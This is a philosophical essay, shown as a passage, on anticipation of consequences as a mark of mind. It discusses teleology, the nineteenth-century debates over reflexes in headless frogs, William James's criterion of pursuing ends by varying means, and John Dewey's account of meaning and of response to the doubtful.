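# Anticipation of consequences as a criterion of mind: James, Dewey, Blanshard and modern accounts of goal-directed behaviour

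## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers and psychologists have long looked for a mark that separates minded behaviour from other movement. One candidate is the anticipation of consequences, on which a creature shows that it has a mind by acting for the sake of an outcome that does not yet exist. William James (1842–1910), the Harvard psychologist and philosopher, made a version of this the test of mentality in 1890. John Dewey (1859–1952) tied mind to a grasp of what things lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Dewey* places him with James and Charles Sanders Peirce among the founders of American pragmatism, the movement that judges ideas by how they work in guiding action. Brand Blanshard (1892–1987) was a Yale philosopher known, according to the Gifford Lectures' *Brand Blanshard*, for defending rationalism and idealism (roughly, the views that reason can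 discover how things must be, and that reality is ultimately the same in kind as thought). In *The Nature of Thought* (1939) he argued that an end can guide thinking before the thinker knows what that end is. The three disagree about whether anyone has to foresee the outcome.

A stone comes loose near the top of a hill, rolls to the bottom and stops. A woman sets out from the same spot, and half an hour later she is standing beside the stone. A record of only where each started and finished would show no difference between them. Most people would still say that she went down in order to get to the bottom, and that the stone just ended up there. What makes that true, if it is true?

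Ordinary English is loose about this, so some terms need defining with the example. A *result* is whatever a process brings about. An *end* is an outcome that someone or something acts in order to bring about. Being at the foot of the hill is a result of the stone's rolling and an end of the woman's walk. Her walk also has results that are no part of its end, such as wearing down her boots and frightening a sheep. She may know in advance that her boots will wear down, so foreseeing an outcome does not make it an end. An end also need not become a result. If she twists her ankle halfway and limps home, she was still walking in order to reach the foot of the hill.

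A *prediction* is a present state that stands for a later event and can turn out wrong. If the walker believes she can cross the footbridge at the bottom, but a flood has carried it off, her belief is mistaken. A physicist could work out from the stone's position and speed where it will be a second from now, but if the stone lodges against a log, nothing about the stone is mistaken.

*Control* is acting to bring a variable to a certain value, or keep it there, despite disturbances. The walker can stay on the path in fog by feeling for gravel and stepping back whenever she feels grass. The variable is her distance from the path, which the wind and the slope keep disturbing, and she doesn't need to predict anything to control it. She can also predict without control. Once she has slipped on wet grass, she may foresee exactly where she will stop but be unable to change it. *Anticipation* is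 using a prediction to choose what to do now. For example, she predicts that the stream will cover the bridge by noon, so at ten o'clock she takes the longer path along the ridge.

Finally, a *teleological explanation* (from the Greek *telos*, end) explains a process by the outcome it is for, as in "She is walking down to catch the bus." Aristotle gives a similar example in the *Physics*. When we ask why a man is walking about and hear that he does it to be healthy, we think we have learned the cause.

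### How an outcome could explain what comes before it

There is an old difficulty with explanations of this kind. Applied to the walker, it goes:

1. Only what exists can act on anything.
2. When the walker sets out, her arrival does not exist.
3. So her arrival cannot act on her setting out.
4. An outcome can explain an act only by acting on it.
5. So her arrival cannot explain her setting out.

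People who state the argument quickly tend to leave out line 4, and several of the replies below amount to rejecting or avoiding it.

The argument dates back at least to the Middle Ages. Pasnau (2001), in *Intentionality and Final Causes*, finds it as a dilemma in John Duns Scotus, who wrote around 1300. An end is by nature not yet achieved, so it cannot already exist, but it must exist to cause anything. The worry persists in biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) reports that the biologist Ernst Mayr listed backwards causation among four reasons why teleological notions remain controversial in the field.

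Denying line 2 doesn't help much with the walker. On some theories of time, past, present and future events all exist, each at its own date, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* notes that causation from the future would need something in the future to do the causing. But in the version where she twists her ankle, her arrival exists at no date, and she was still walking in order to arrive. Whatever explains the walk has to be there in the failed case as well as the successful one, so it can't be the arrival itself. Pruss (2015) similarly holds that when an interfering cause prevents success, a teleology already present in the agent still explains what the agent was doing, with no causation from the future.

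So the main replies all look for something that is in place by the time the walk begins. There are four of them:

- The walker has a present idea of being at the foot of the hill, and the idea helps to produce her steps.
- A present mechanism in her registers the gap between where she is and where she is going, and corrects it.
- In the past, outcomes of this sort mattered to her or to her ancestors, and she walks now because they did.
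- She has a present tendency towards the outcome, which belongs to the kind of thing she is.

Most people would probably appeal first to an idea of the end, and this was the standard medieval answer. Thomas Aquinas said that the end comes last in execution but first in the agent's thoughts. Pasnau points out that Aquinas could be conceding that the end itself causes nothing and that only the thought of it is a cause. Or he could mean, as the Persian philosopher Avicenna did, that the end itself exists in the soul before it exists in the world, and acts from there. Pasnau takes Aquinas to have meant the second, stronger claim.

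If the future can bear on the present only through an idea, then anything that acts for an end needs a mind to hold that idea, either its own or someone else's. Aquinas believed that everything in nature acts for an end, and he concluded that every work of nature is the work of an intelligent substance, so that even a stone goes where God inclines it. Anyone who rejects this conclusion can restrict ends to creatures that have ideas of them, or can choose one of the other three replies, which allow a thing to have an end that nobody foresees. The theories of mind that follow differ mainly over this choice.

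### Evidence of mind, the nature of mind, and the ascription of ends

Suppose a tree has fallen across a path. A rolling stone would stop against it, but a walker would go round. From her detour we might easily infer any of three claims: that it is good evidence of a mind, that having a mind consists in being able to do this sort of thing, or that we are right to say she is pursuing an end. These claims answer different questions, and an argument for one may not support the others.

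A *criterion of mind* is a test for whether mind is present, so it is a kind of evidence. Klein (2016), in *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog*, explains this with an example from Bertrand Russell. A card in a library catalogue is a mark that the book is on the shelf. The card is neither necessary nor sufficient for the book to be there. Librarians sometimes leave the card in place when a reader has taken the book, for example, and nobody supposes that being on the shelf *consists in* having a card. The card is still an extremely useful guide. Klein adds that exceptions must be rare and that, ideally, we should be able to explain them.

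A single mindless machine that gets round fallen trees would be enough to refute the claim that minds consist in the ability to get round obstacles. It would count for much less against the claim that getting round obstacles is a mark of mind. How much it would count depends on how common such machines are and whether we can tell them apart from walkers in some other way.

Ascribing ends is a separate matter, because people ascribe them to things they don't think have minds. Physiologists say that the heart beats in order to circulate the blood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the name "teleonaturalism" for accounts of how such statements can be true without appeal to anything mental. If any of these accounts succeeds, having an end does not by itself show that a thing has a mind, and a defender of the criterion will have to say which ends, or which ways of pursuing them, do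 show it. Immanuel Kant was more sceptical. He held that we cannot help seeing organisms as purposive, but that their purposiveness is only apparent and results from the limits of our faculties. On that view we might have good reason to talk of ends in nature even if there are none. Minds also seem to exist at moments when they are pursuing nothing. The walker lying in the sun at the bottom feels warm, but she need not be pursuing any end.

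### Final causes, and their removal from physics

Aristotle distinguished four kinds of answer to the question why something is so. For a statue, one can cite the bronze, the form, the sculptor and what the statue is for. The last of these is the *final cause*, that for the sake of which a thing comes about, and it did not need a planner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plato had explained the order of the world by a divine craftsman, whereas Aristotle located the end of an organism's development within the organism. In his physics, even the stone has something like an internal end. *Physics, Book II* lists earth alongside plants and animals among the things that have their own inner principle of motion and rest. Modern readers find the contrast between the stone and the walker obvious partly because they no longer think that earth has a natural place towards which it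 moves.

*Teleology Past and Present* credits Galileo with banishing final causes from physics. Baruch Spinoza attacked them on principle. If a stone falls from a roof and kills a man, he argued, the believer in final causes treats the death as a cause of the fall, and so reverses cause and effect. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thinks Spinoza must have meant more, since hardly anyone could believe that a future event causes a present one. On Bennett's reading, Spinoza also denied that our present *thoughts* of future events explain what we do. Pasnau replies that Spinoza need not have meant more, because many late medieval philosophers did accept that future events can be causes. If the view Bennett attributes to Spinoza is right, the walker's idea of arriving explains the walk no better than the arrival does.

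People continued to explain living things by their purposes for longer. Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection then explained how organisms come to fit their surroundings without a designer, though his contemporaries disagreed about whether he had removed teleology from biology or given it a new basis.

### The quarrel over reflexes

By Darwin's time physiologists were arguing about the same problem within a single body. René Descartes had noticed that we blink when a friend moves his hand quickly towards our eyes, even though we know he will not hurt us. He thought the body's mechanism produced the blink without the soul. Later physiologists called such a movement a *reflex*. A stimulus sends an impulse along the nerves to the spinal cord or brain, and the impulse returns to the muscles without any act of will. Descartes went further and held that animals are machines with no consciousness.

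In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published an experiment in which a decapitated frog seemed to act with purpose, though only reflexes were expected. He put acid on the frog's thigh, and the frog wiped it off with one foot. He then cut off that foot and applied the acid again. The frog typically used the other foot, or rubbed the thigh against a nearby surface. Pflüger concluded that the spinal cord produces a consciousness of its own. The philosopher Rudolph Lotze objected that the frog's nervous system could have acquired these movements through training before the decapitation. His explanation is harder to apply to a variant in which the experimenter lays the frog on its back, holds one leg straight up and puts acid on it. The frog raises its other leg to the same odd position and wipes, a movement few frogs can have practised.

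George Henry Lewes, the English critic and physiologist, argued from the results that any behaviour taken as a sign of sensation and will can also be found in a frog without a brain. He concluded that either such a frog feels and wills, or behaviour gives us no reason to think that whole animals do.

Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, accepted the second alternative. *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (Huxley, 1874) begins with people whose spinal cord has been severed. Such a man feels nothing in his feet, yet his legs draw up if someone tickles his soles. Huxley infers that the man's cord produces a purposive movement without consciousness, and that a frog's cord very probably does the same. He then extends the argument to whole animals, and then to people. He sees no evidence that consciousness ever changes what a body does, and compares it to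 the steam-whistle of a locomotive, which accompanies the engine's work without influencing it. He calls animals and people "conscious automata".

Both steps are open to challenge. The injured man can report only what reaches his brain, so his testimony doesn't exclude a second consciousness lower down, and Huxley admitted that logic could not make someone who believed in one give up the belief. The step to whole animals is weaker. A movement can occur without consciousness in a damaged body, but this does not show that consciousness has no effect in an intact one. If Huxley was right, though, the first reply to the puzzle about time fails, since the walker's idea of arriving would accompany her walk without helping to produce it.

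Experiments settled a good deal about frogs, including that the wiping movement survives even when the spinal cord is cut below the brain stem. But according to Klein, no experiment settled whether purposive choice is a mark of consciousness, because each side could explain every result. Physiologists moved on because reflex explanations proved productive. By 1911 a Harvard laboratory manual for students stated, without citing any study, that purposive movements are not necessarily intended. Klein seems right to regard this as a convention that physiologists adopted. The success of their research was a good reason to stop using purposive choice as a test of consciousness in the laboratory, but a much weaker reason to think the test was unreliable.

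James wrote *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) while the dispute was still open, and he expected the two sides to go on countering each other's arguments indefinitely. He drew on the same experiments for his own criterion but declined to say whether Pflüger and Lewes had been right about the frog.

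## William James: a fixed end reached by varying means

James needed a criterion of mind to decide which bodily movements belonged in a psychology book. He thought that every mental state affects the body, but the body also does a great deal with no obvious help from the mind. In the first chapter of the *Principles*, he approaches the problem by comparing several things that seem to want something.

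### Filings, bubbles, a lover and a frog

If you sprinkle iron filings on a table and bring a magnet near, they fly through the air and stick to it. If you cover the magnet's poles with a card, the filings press against the card forever, although they could reach the magnet by going round the edge. Similarly, if you blow air bubbles into the bottom of a pail of water, they rise and join the air. If you invert a jar full of water over the pail, the bubbles rise and stay trapped under the top of the jar, although they could get free by sinking a little and passing under the rim.

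Romeo wants Juliet as the filings want the magnet, James writes, and with nothing in the way he moves towards her in as straight a line. If someone builds a wall between them, Romeo climbs over it or finds another way round, rather than the two lovers standing with their faces pressed against opposite sides. A frog at the bottom of a jar of water also swims straight up at first, like the bubble, when it needs to breathe. If an inverted jar blocks its way, it soon stops pushing at the glass and explores until it has gone down again and found a way round the brim.

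So we learn very little from watching an unobstructed movement. The test is to change the conditions and see what happens to the path and the outcome. The filings follow a fixed path, and it is an accident whether it leads to the magnet, while Romeo has a fixed end and can change his path indefinitely to reach it.

A stream that meets a boulder also takes a new path to the same lake, so varying the path isn't enough to show a mind. But the stream never has to run uphill, whereas the frog has to swim down, away from the air, which the bubble can't do. James mentions the descent in both examples but leaves it out of his formula, which is that the mark of mentality is "the pursuance of future ends and the choice of means for their attainment". He thinks everybody already uses this test. We call sticks and stones senseless because they move only when something pushes them, and then without any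 sign of choice. He also applies the test to the universe. In his view, people who can't help seeing the universe as existing for the sake of something put intelligence at the heart of it and have a religion, while people who see only the present growing out of the past are materialists.

### An outward claim and an inward claim

James makes two claims here. The first is that when conditions change, an intelligent agent does something different and reaches the same end, which anybody could observe. The second is that this happens because "the idea of the yet unrealized end" works together with the conditions to determine what the agent does. This is the first of the four replies to the puzzle about time, on which a present idea helps determine the action, as the future outcome can't. James joins the two claims with the word "for", as if the second plainly explained the first.

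The first claim lends the second some support. If Romeo has an idea of being with Juliet, we would expect him to look for a ladder when he finds the gate locked, and we would not expect this of something with a single fixed response. But an idea isn't the only thing that could produce the pattern. Suppose that lack of air makes a frog swim about in all directions, and that breathing makes it stop. Under the jar, this frog will bump into the glass, go sideways, go down, and sooner or later come up outside the rim. It has reached the usual end by an unusual path, and all it needed was a discomfort that lasted until it breathed, not an idea of the surface. James's description of a frog that "restlessly" explores fits this animal as well as one that is thinking of air. Later writers who studied the outward pattern called it persistence, and could define it without mentioning ideas.

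James might answer that the restless frog isn't *choosing* a means. He is right if choosing requires comparing routes in thought before taking one, and anything that chooses must then have ideas. But we couldn't tell that a frog had chosen in this sense just by seeing it get out. If choosing is only making different movements in different conditions, we can observe it, but it doesn't imply an idea. The chapter doesn't make clear which sense James intends. A frog that went straight to the rim on its second trial would be better evidence of an idea, though habit might explain that too.

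### Pflüger, Lewes and Goltz on what a frog can do without its brain

The scientific examples in the chapter come from the dispute over reflexes. James describes how Pflüger's headless frog, after losing one foot, wiped off acid with the other. Pflüger and Lewes reasoned that if the frog were a mere machine, the irritated skin would set off the right leg as a trigger fires its own barrel of a shotgun. Pulling that trigger when its barrel is empty doesn't fire the other barrel, so a frog without its right foot would wave the stump in the air and keep its left leg still. James notes that experimenters do sometimes see this, but often the left foot comes up and wipes. On Pflüger and Lewes's reasoning, this is to be expected if the frog is moving in order to get rid of the acid, since failure would leave it dissatisfied and it would keep trying until something worked.

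The shotgun seems a poor model of the frog even if the frog is a machine, because the acid stays on the skin after the first wipe fails and continues to irritate it. In his third chapter, James describes a law he calls the summation of stimuli, by which stimuli too weak to set off a nerve centre singly can do so together. In one experiment on a dog's brain, the muscle began to contract only after 106 electric shocks in quick succession. James doesn't apply this law to the wiping frog, but a mechanical frog might work this way, with the irritation building up until it sets off the other leg. That account might be false, but the argument about triggers doesn't rule it out.

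The German physiologist Friedrich Goltz worked with frogs that had lost only their cerebral hemispheres, the large upper part of the brain. When he put a glass bell over such a frog in water, it often went back down and came out under the rim, as an intact frog does. He also found that a brainless frog on its back would turn over even with one leg sewn up, although it had to use very different movements. Goltz concluded that the hemispheres are not the only seat of intellect in frogs. James remarks that the final end, as well as the irritant, seems to determine these movements, "though the irritant of course is what makes the end desired". A sceptic could use this concession to argue that the irritant, which is present throughout, may explain the movements by itself.

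James adds an argument about mistakes from the philosopher Otto Liebmann. A clock that runs slow doesn't notice the error and try to catch up. A man whose brain is out of order may say "Twice four are two", but he at once realises his mistake. Both the clock and the brain obey mechanical laws whether they go right or wrong, so Liebmann thought the man must be judging himself by something else, the purpose his brain ought to serve. The contrast is less sharp now that some clocks check themselves against a radio signal and correct their errors, though nobody thinks they are aware of being slow.

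James then says that he need not discuss whether these authors did justice to the premises of their cases. He cites them to show that they all appeal to one principle, that only acts done for an end and showing a choice of means are "indubitable expressions of Mind". In the chapter, the experiments are therefore evidence that physiologists used this test, but not that it gives the right answer about a frog.

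### Where James limits the test

James says that before confidently ascribing intelligence to a frog's spinal cord, a physiologist checks that the useful result stays the same when someone alters the machinery that produces it. Usefulness alone is not enough, because plants grow and animals digest in ways that benefit them, and most people attribute this to automatic mechanism.

He also thinks that the boundary of the mental is vague and that psychologists shouldn't be pedantic about it. People can walk, do up buttons, play the piano and say their prayers while thinking about something else. These acts achieve what the same people once aimed at deliberately, so James is willing to study them when they throw light on the main subject. He defends this looseness by praising the English philosopher Herbert Spencer's formula that life and mind both consist in "the adjustment of inner to outer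 relations". James calls it "vagueness incarnate" but fertile, because it places the mind in an environment. His own criterion requires more than adjustment. If Romeo saw the wall and went home, he would have adjusted to it, but he would have given up his end instead of finding another way to reach it. According to *Introduction to William James*, James had complained as early as 1878 that Spencer treated the mind as passively conforming to its surroundings, whereas an organism brings its own interests to them.

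James uses the criterion to mark out the subject matter of the book only "so far as action enters into it", so he can still attribute a mind to someone who feels something without acting.

In his second chapter, James describes a man who enters a station, hears the conductor call "All aboard!" and runs for the train. He stumbles and his hands shoot out to break the fall. A cinder gets into his eye, which shuts and waters. The running is voluntary, the eye's response is a reflex, and the movement of the hands is somewhere in between. But all three suit the circumstances, and James concedes that an observer who couldn't perceive the man's consciousness might be unable to tell which he willed. This is awkward for a criterion based on the choice of suitable means, because by that test all three look intelligent.

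This is less damaging than it sounds, at least for the man at the station, because the observer in the example only watches and could learn more by interfering. If a porter shuts the gate, the man will look for another way onto the platform, but if something blocks his tears from reaching the cinder, they won't take another route. Interfering doesn't help with the frog, however, because the experimenters have already done so and still disagree.

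### What the hemispheres add

James describes what frogs can do with different amounts of brain. A frog with only a spinal cord doesn't breathe, and it stays on its back if you lay it there. It still wipes off acid, as regularly, James says, as a jumping-jack's legs twitch when you pull the string. A frog missing only its hemispheres turns over, swims, and jumps over obstacles it sees, but it hardly moves unless something prompts it, and it lets a fly crawl over its nose. James calls this frog a machine because it seems to contain "no incalculable element". An experimenter can get the response he wants from it almost as reliably as an organist gets a note by pulling out a stop. An intact frog tries to escape in all sorts of ways, hunts different prey by different methods, and can't be relied on to do any of these things.

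Unpredictability is a different test from the one in the first chapter. Dice are unpredictable but pursue no end, and we can often predict that Romeo will reach Juliet without being able to predict how. The two tests give different results for Goltz's frog, which passes the first by getting out from under the bell but belongs to the class James now calls machines.

James is interested in the hemispheres because they let an animal respond to absent objects as well as present ones. He says the lower centres act from present sensations alone, while the hemispheres act from "considerations", meaning expectations of the sensations that will follow if one does this or that. When he steps aside from a rattlesnake, he is moved by images of its head darting, a pain in his leg, swelling, delirium and the ruin of his hopes. These images all come from things he has felt or witnessed before.

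He borrows an account of how this could happen from the Austrian anatomist Theodor Meynert. A baby sees a candle flame for the first time:

1. The sight of the flame sets off a reflex of reaching. The burn sets off a reflex of pulling back.
2. The sight, the reach, the burn and the pulling back each leave a trace in the hemispheres, and the traces become linked in that order.
3. The next time the baby sees a flame, the reaching reflex starts again, but the sight also arouses the ideas of reaching, being burnt and pulling back.
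4. If these ideas are stronger than the present sensation, the last of them sets off the movement of pulling back, and the hand stops before it reaches the flame.

The idea of the burn now comes before the burn and can prevent it. Nothing acts backwards in time, because the baby's expectation consists of memories of past events, recalled before similar events happen. This is why James can say that an animal with hemispheres "acts in anticipation of future things".

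For James, anticipation comes in degrees. In his example, a tired traveller throws himself down on damp ground under a maple tree, remembers his rheumatism, and gets up again. James ranks people by how far ahead they look, starting with the tramp who lives from hour to hour and the bohemian who lives from day to day. Above them come the bachelor who builds for one life, the father who acts for the next generation, the patriot who thinks of many generations, and finally the philosopher and the saint, who care about humanity and eternity. How far ahead someone looks seems a doubtful measure of intelligence by itself, because a person can plan for the distant future and be badly wrong about it.

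James did not think the line between the hemispheres and the lower centres was so clean. Schrader, who worked in Goltz's laboratory, operated with more care and kept his frogs alive for longer. Some of them moved about spontaneously, ate flies and buried themselves in the ground. His pigeons without hemispheres would fly to a table rather than a bar at the same distance, and came down from a high perch in stages. But they treated a cat, a stone and another pigeon alike, as things that took up space. James concludes that the lower centres have some spontaneity and choice, that the hemispheres have instincts of their own, and that all nerve centres probably are, or once were, organs of consciousness. Even the spinal cord may have "some little power of will". James declined to judge Pflüger and Lewes in the first chapter, but he leans cautiously towards them in the second. Goltz thought that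 the frog's cord could not adapt to anything new, but James suggests in a footnote that a beheaded frog may not live long enough to learn.

### The automatist's objection

The candle story involves currents in nerves as well as ideas, which invites an objection. If every idea comes with a brain process, and the brain process is enough to move the hand, the idea plays no part in causing the movement. In chapter 5, James puts the case for this view as strongly as he can. Like Huxley's argument, the case starts with the spinal cord and treats the brain as only a more complicated mechanism of the same kind. The English philosopher Shadworth Hodgson compared feelings to the colours of the stones in a mosaic, which play no part in holding the stones together. On this view, if we knew enough about Shakespeare's nervous system and surroundings, we could explain every mark on the manuscript of *Hamlet*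 without mentioning a thought.

Philosophers now call this doctrine epiphenomenalism. If it is true, James's outward claim still holds, since Romeo gets over the wall. But the inward claim is false, because Romeo's idea of Juliet doesn't help him over it.

James had some sympathy with the view. As a medical student in 1869 he began an essay in support of it, but stopped when he saw that he had no proof. He points out that the argument from the cord to the brain works equally well in reverse. We know that consciousness accompanies our own intelligent acts, so perhaps a dimmer consciousness accompanies the cord's. He also answers the objection that nobody can imagine how an idea could move matter. Charles Mercier, who defended this objection, had challenged readers to picture the idea of a beefsteak binding two molecules together. James replies that since David Hume it has been just as hard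 to picture *anything* binding them together, so the difficulty is not special to ideas. Both replies are good, but they leave the question open.

James's positive case begins with a drawback of large hemispheres. A brain that responds to the slightest hint can adapt to almost anything, but for the same reason it is as likely to do a crazy thing as a sane one. James compares its performances to throws of dice, and suggests that consciousness loads the dice. Consciousness is always selecting, and it strengthens the nerve currents that lead towards its ends and weakens the others. He doesn't claim to know how it does this.

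For James, consciousness itself creates these ends. Physically, survival is just something that happens if the organs work in a certain way, and in other circumstances the organs would "quite as cheerfully" bring about the animal's death. Survival becomes an end only when a conscious being requires it. James calls every consciousness "a fighter for ends", many of which would not be ends without it. This goes beyond the first chapter, where Romeo's end was given and his mind had only to find the means. It also implies that a process without consciousness has no ends of its own, however reliably it produces a result, which conflicts with the view that hearts literally beat in order to circulate blood.

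The argument from dice has a gap, because something other than consciousness might load them. In Meynert's scheme, one burn is enough to bias the baby's brain away from the flame, and an automatist can attribute this bias to the traces the burn leaves. James adds that consciousness is most intense when we hesitate, as before a dangerous leap, and fades when we act from habit. We would expect this if its function were to settle doubtful cases. But the brain is probably also doing something more complicated when we hesitate, and the automatist can say that this is why it produces more consciousness. James also argues from recovery after brain damage. Animals that have lost part of the brain often return to normal behaviour, and he thinks this more natural if a consciousness is there to notice errors and check them. Yet he accepts that some of the recovery happens because the wound stops suppressing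 parts that were intact all along.

Philosophers still discuss his last argument, which concerns pleasure and pain. Burns, suffocation and hunger are unpleasant, while eating, resting and breathing freely are pleasant. If feelings affect behaviour, natural selection can explain this pattern, because an animal that enjoyed suffocating would put its head under water and die within about five minutes. If feelings don't affect behaviour, it is hard to see why burning doesn't feel delightful and breathing agonising.

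The usual reply today, which the philosopher Frank Jackson first gave in 1982, is that feelings could be by-products. Natural selection often preserves a useless trait because it comes attached to a useful one. Klein (2019), in *William James’s Objection to Epiphenomenalism*, argues that James had thought about by-products and had sensible criteria for spotting them. James took the morbid fear of heights to be one, because it varies enormously between people and does more harm than good. The pains of injury, by contrast, are nearly universal and come in a rich and stable order. For example, practically everyone finds passing a gallstone worse than having chapped lips. Klein notes that biologists treat this sort of complexity as a sign of selection. Robinson (2014), who rejects James's argument, writes in *James’s Evolutionary Argument* that it can be attacked but "remains formidable".

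An epiphenomenalist could say that selection shaped the brain states, and that the feelings get their complexity from those states. This seems a fair answer to the point about complexity, but it doesn't explain why the harmful brain states hurt when they might have come with equally complex pleasures, so James's original question remains largely unanswered.

Even if the argument works, it supports less than James's criterion needs. It would show that a present pain can make an animal pull its foot away, which an animal can do without any idea of what will happen next. For the argument to cover Romeo and the wall, the *thought* of an absent pleasure or pain must also move the body. James assumes this in his story of the burnt child, but an automatist could accept that pains have effects and still deny that the memory of one does.

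## John Dewey: meanings that foresee consequences and guide action

In *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896), Dewey retold James's 1890 story of the baby and the candle to show that psychologists were dividing behaviour in the wrong places. On the usual account, the sight of the flame is a stimulus and reaching is the response. The burn is then a second stimulus, and pulling back is the second response. Dewey accepted this as a rough practical description, but he thought it left psychologists with separate events and no good explanation of how they fit together. According to Dong and Chen's *Deweyan Reflex Arc* (2022), cognitive scientists still use the article often.

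### The child and the candle

Dewey's own version goes like this:

1. The child looks at the flame. Looking is already an act, because he turns his head and focuses his eyes, and these movements help to determine what he sees.
2. He reaches. His eyes guide his hand, and the reaching keeps his eyes on the flame. If his eyes wander, his hand goes astray.
3. He burns his fingers. The pain comes as the outcome of that looking and reaching, so he experiences it together with the light.
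4. The next time, he sees a light that will hurt if he touches it, and he no longer simply reaches.

The light now has a *meaning*, in the sense Dewey used for the rest of his career. It signifies a further consequence, and this guides how the child responds. Dewey says the child responds "into" the stimulus as well as to it, because by reaching he finds out what he was looking at. Dewey therefore prefers the term "circuit" to "arc".

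In James's account, taken from Meynert, the hand also stops short, because the ideas left by the first burn are stronger than the present sensation. The difference appears when a child has had more varied experiences. Dewey's colleague George Herbert Mead describes such a case in *Suggestions Toward A Theory of the Philosophical Disciplines* (1900). The child has reached for bright things many times, and has sometimes had a delightful game, sometimes found something good to eat, and sometimes burnt himself. When he sees another bright light, he has at least two tendencies to act, one of which is to draw his hand away.

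Dewey thinks that, for this child, deciding whether to reach is the same as deciding what sort of light it is. The child has some image of the movements he might make and of what each would be worth to him. Because these conflict, his half-started reach stops, and he attends to the light until he can tell what it is. If Meynert's ideas simply compete in strength, the child should reach or pull back according to which is stronger. On Dewey's account, he should first look harder. James could add an impulse to look, but looking is already central to Dewey's account.

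Dewey also says that the burn *is* the original seeing, enlarged and changed. This seems an exaggeration, since a child who backs into a hot stove in the dark is burned without first seeing anything. But the theory of meaning depends only on the weaker claim that, because of the burn, the child in Dewey's example now treats the light as a sign of pain.

Once experience has settled what to do, the doubt disappears, and Dewey thinks any awareness of a stimulus as a stimulus disappears with it. The touch of eggs makes a hen sit, and the touch of the floor keeps a person walking. These acts come in a useful order, but Dewey points out that one could say the same of a plant producing seed, the circulation of the blood, or a self-binding reaper (a machine that cuts grain and ties it up). He leaves open whether any of these really has an end. James asked whether a creature finds a new route when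 we block the old one, while Dewey looked for a moment when the creature's own activities conflict and it has to find out what it is dealing with.

Dewey also warns against reading the features of a finished process back into the events that led up to it. Once a child has learnt about flames, we can say that a flame is a stimulus to keep away, but it's a mistake to say this of a child who is still finding out. Counting the walker's arrival among the causes of her walk is a similar mistake. He remarks that if the outcome had already existed, the process would have been unnecessary.

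### Present signs of absent things

In *The Need for a Recovery of Philosophy*, Dewey (1917) defines intelligence by the use of given facts as signs of things that haven't happened yet. A child who stops short of a flame, for example, uses its light as a sign that touching it would hurt.

He argues for this from the situation of living things. Their surroundings help them in some ways and harm them in others, and they can't rely on the help to last. Whatever an organism does changes its surroundings in some way, and the change may affect it in turn. So it can't avoid intervening, and can only do so blindly or with some idea of what will follow. A farmer with cut hay in her field may see dark clouds, take them as a sign of rain and bring the hay in. If the clouds mean nothing to her, she will still do something, perhaps cut more hay, but whether it is the right thing will be a matter of luck.

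Dewey concludes that anticipation is "more primary than recollection", meaning that the past matters to a living thing because of what it indicates about the future. He can't mean that anticipation comes first in time, since somebody had to see rain follow certain clouds before anybody could expect it. His claim fits a farmer who sees such clouds and expects rain better than it fits a widow looking through old photographs. Dewey calls dwelling on the past for its own sake reminiscence and objects to calling it knowledge, but the widow is surely using her mind.

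Dewey also says that a creature's capacity for inference measures how far it can systematically extend its control of the future. The measure is imperfect because inference gives control only to a creature that can act on what it infers, which the walker sliding on wet grass cannot do.

### Mind as a system of meanings

The farmer probably learned about clouds from other people, and in *Experience and Nature* (1925) Dewey makes this social side of meaning central to his theory of mind. Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Dewey's Experience and Nature* (2014) collects the main passages. Dewey writes that meaning is primarily a property of cooperative behaviour and only secondarily a property of objects. One of his examples is a traffic officer's whistle. It means "stop" because the officer and the drivers have a practice of acting together on it, not because the sound has any natural power to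 stop a car. A driver who brakes is counting on the others to do their part.

Communication also lets people deal with things that are far away or don't exist. The burnt child in the 1896 article has to see a flame to be warned by it, but his mother can say at noon that they will want candles that night, when there are none in the house.

Dewey then defines mind as the whole system of meanings at work in an organism's life, and consciousness as the awareness of some of these meanings at a given moment. When a doctor listens to a patient's chest, she may be conscious of only one odd sound, but it strikes her as odd because of what she has learnt about lungs. Most of her mind, including this knowledge, is in the background and persists when her attention moves on. In *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey (1922) had already described mind as a system of beliefs, desires and purposes that forms as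 people's biological aptitudes interact with a social environment.

This definition helps with one worry about connecting mind with ends. The walker lying in the sun at the foot of the hill isn't pursuing anything, but she still has a mind by this definition, because the meanings she has acquired remain in her habits and would affect what she did if a wasp landed on her arm. But for Dewey, a sensation that signifies nothing further, such as her pleasant sensation of warmth, is a feeling but not yet mind. Anyone who thinks feeling warm is as good an example of the mental as any other will reject the definition.

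The definition also changes the automatist's question of whether the memory of a burn does anything to move the child's hand. Dewey calls it a fallacy to treat consciousness as a power that brings about changes. On his view, saying that the light means pain describes how the child's activity, including that of the nerves, is now organised. The meaning is therefore not a separate thing that might have no effect. But if the dread the child feels is something more than this organisation, Dewey hasn't shown that the dread does anything.

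### Response to the doubtful

In the article on the reflex arc, Dewey held that conscious attention begins where habit fails. In *The Supremacy Of Method*, a chapter of *The Quest for Certainty* (1929), he turns this idea into a definition of mind as "response to the doubtful as such", the only definition he knows that he thinks goes to the heart of the matter. A situation is doubtful when its outcome is uncertain and could be good or bad.

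Dewey distinguishes several grades of response. In the table below, the stone is his example, and the rest applies his descriptions to a river in flood.

| At the river | Grade | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The current rolls a stone along and smashes it. | Inanimate reaction | How things turn out makes no difference to the stone. |
| A willow on the bank puts out new roots. | Organic response | Its growth now prepares the conditions for its later growth. If this continuity breaks, it dies. |
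| A deer comes to the edge, stops, and stands with its ears up. | Mental response | It hesitates because the water might be safe or dangerous. |
| A hiker pushes a stick into the water to find the bottom, and throws in a branch to see how fast it goes. | Intellectual response | She works out what the trouble is and acts so as to settle it before she commits herself. |

The hiker's behaviour illustrates Dewey's description of thinking as deferred action. She puts off the one act she couldn't take back, and meanwhile learns from other actions what would happen if she tried it. At first the river as a whole seems risky. By the time she is asking whether the water is deeper than her waist, she has turned a doubtful situation into a *problem*, which she can investigate.

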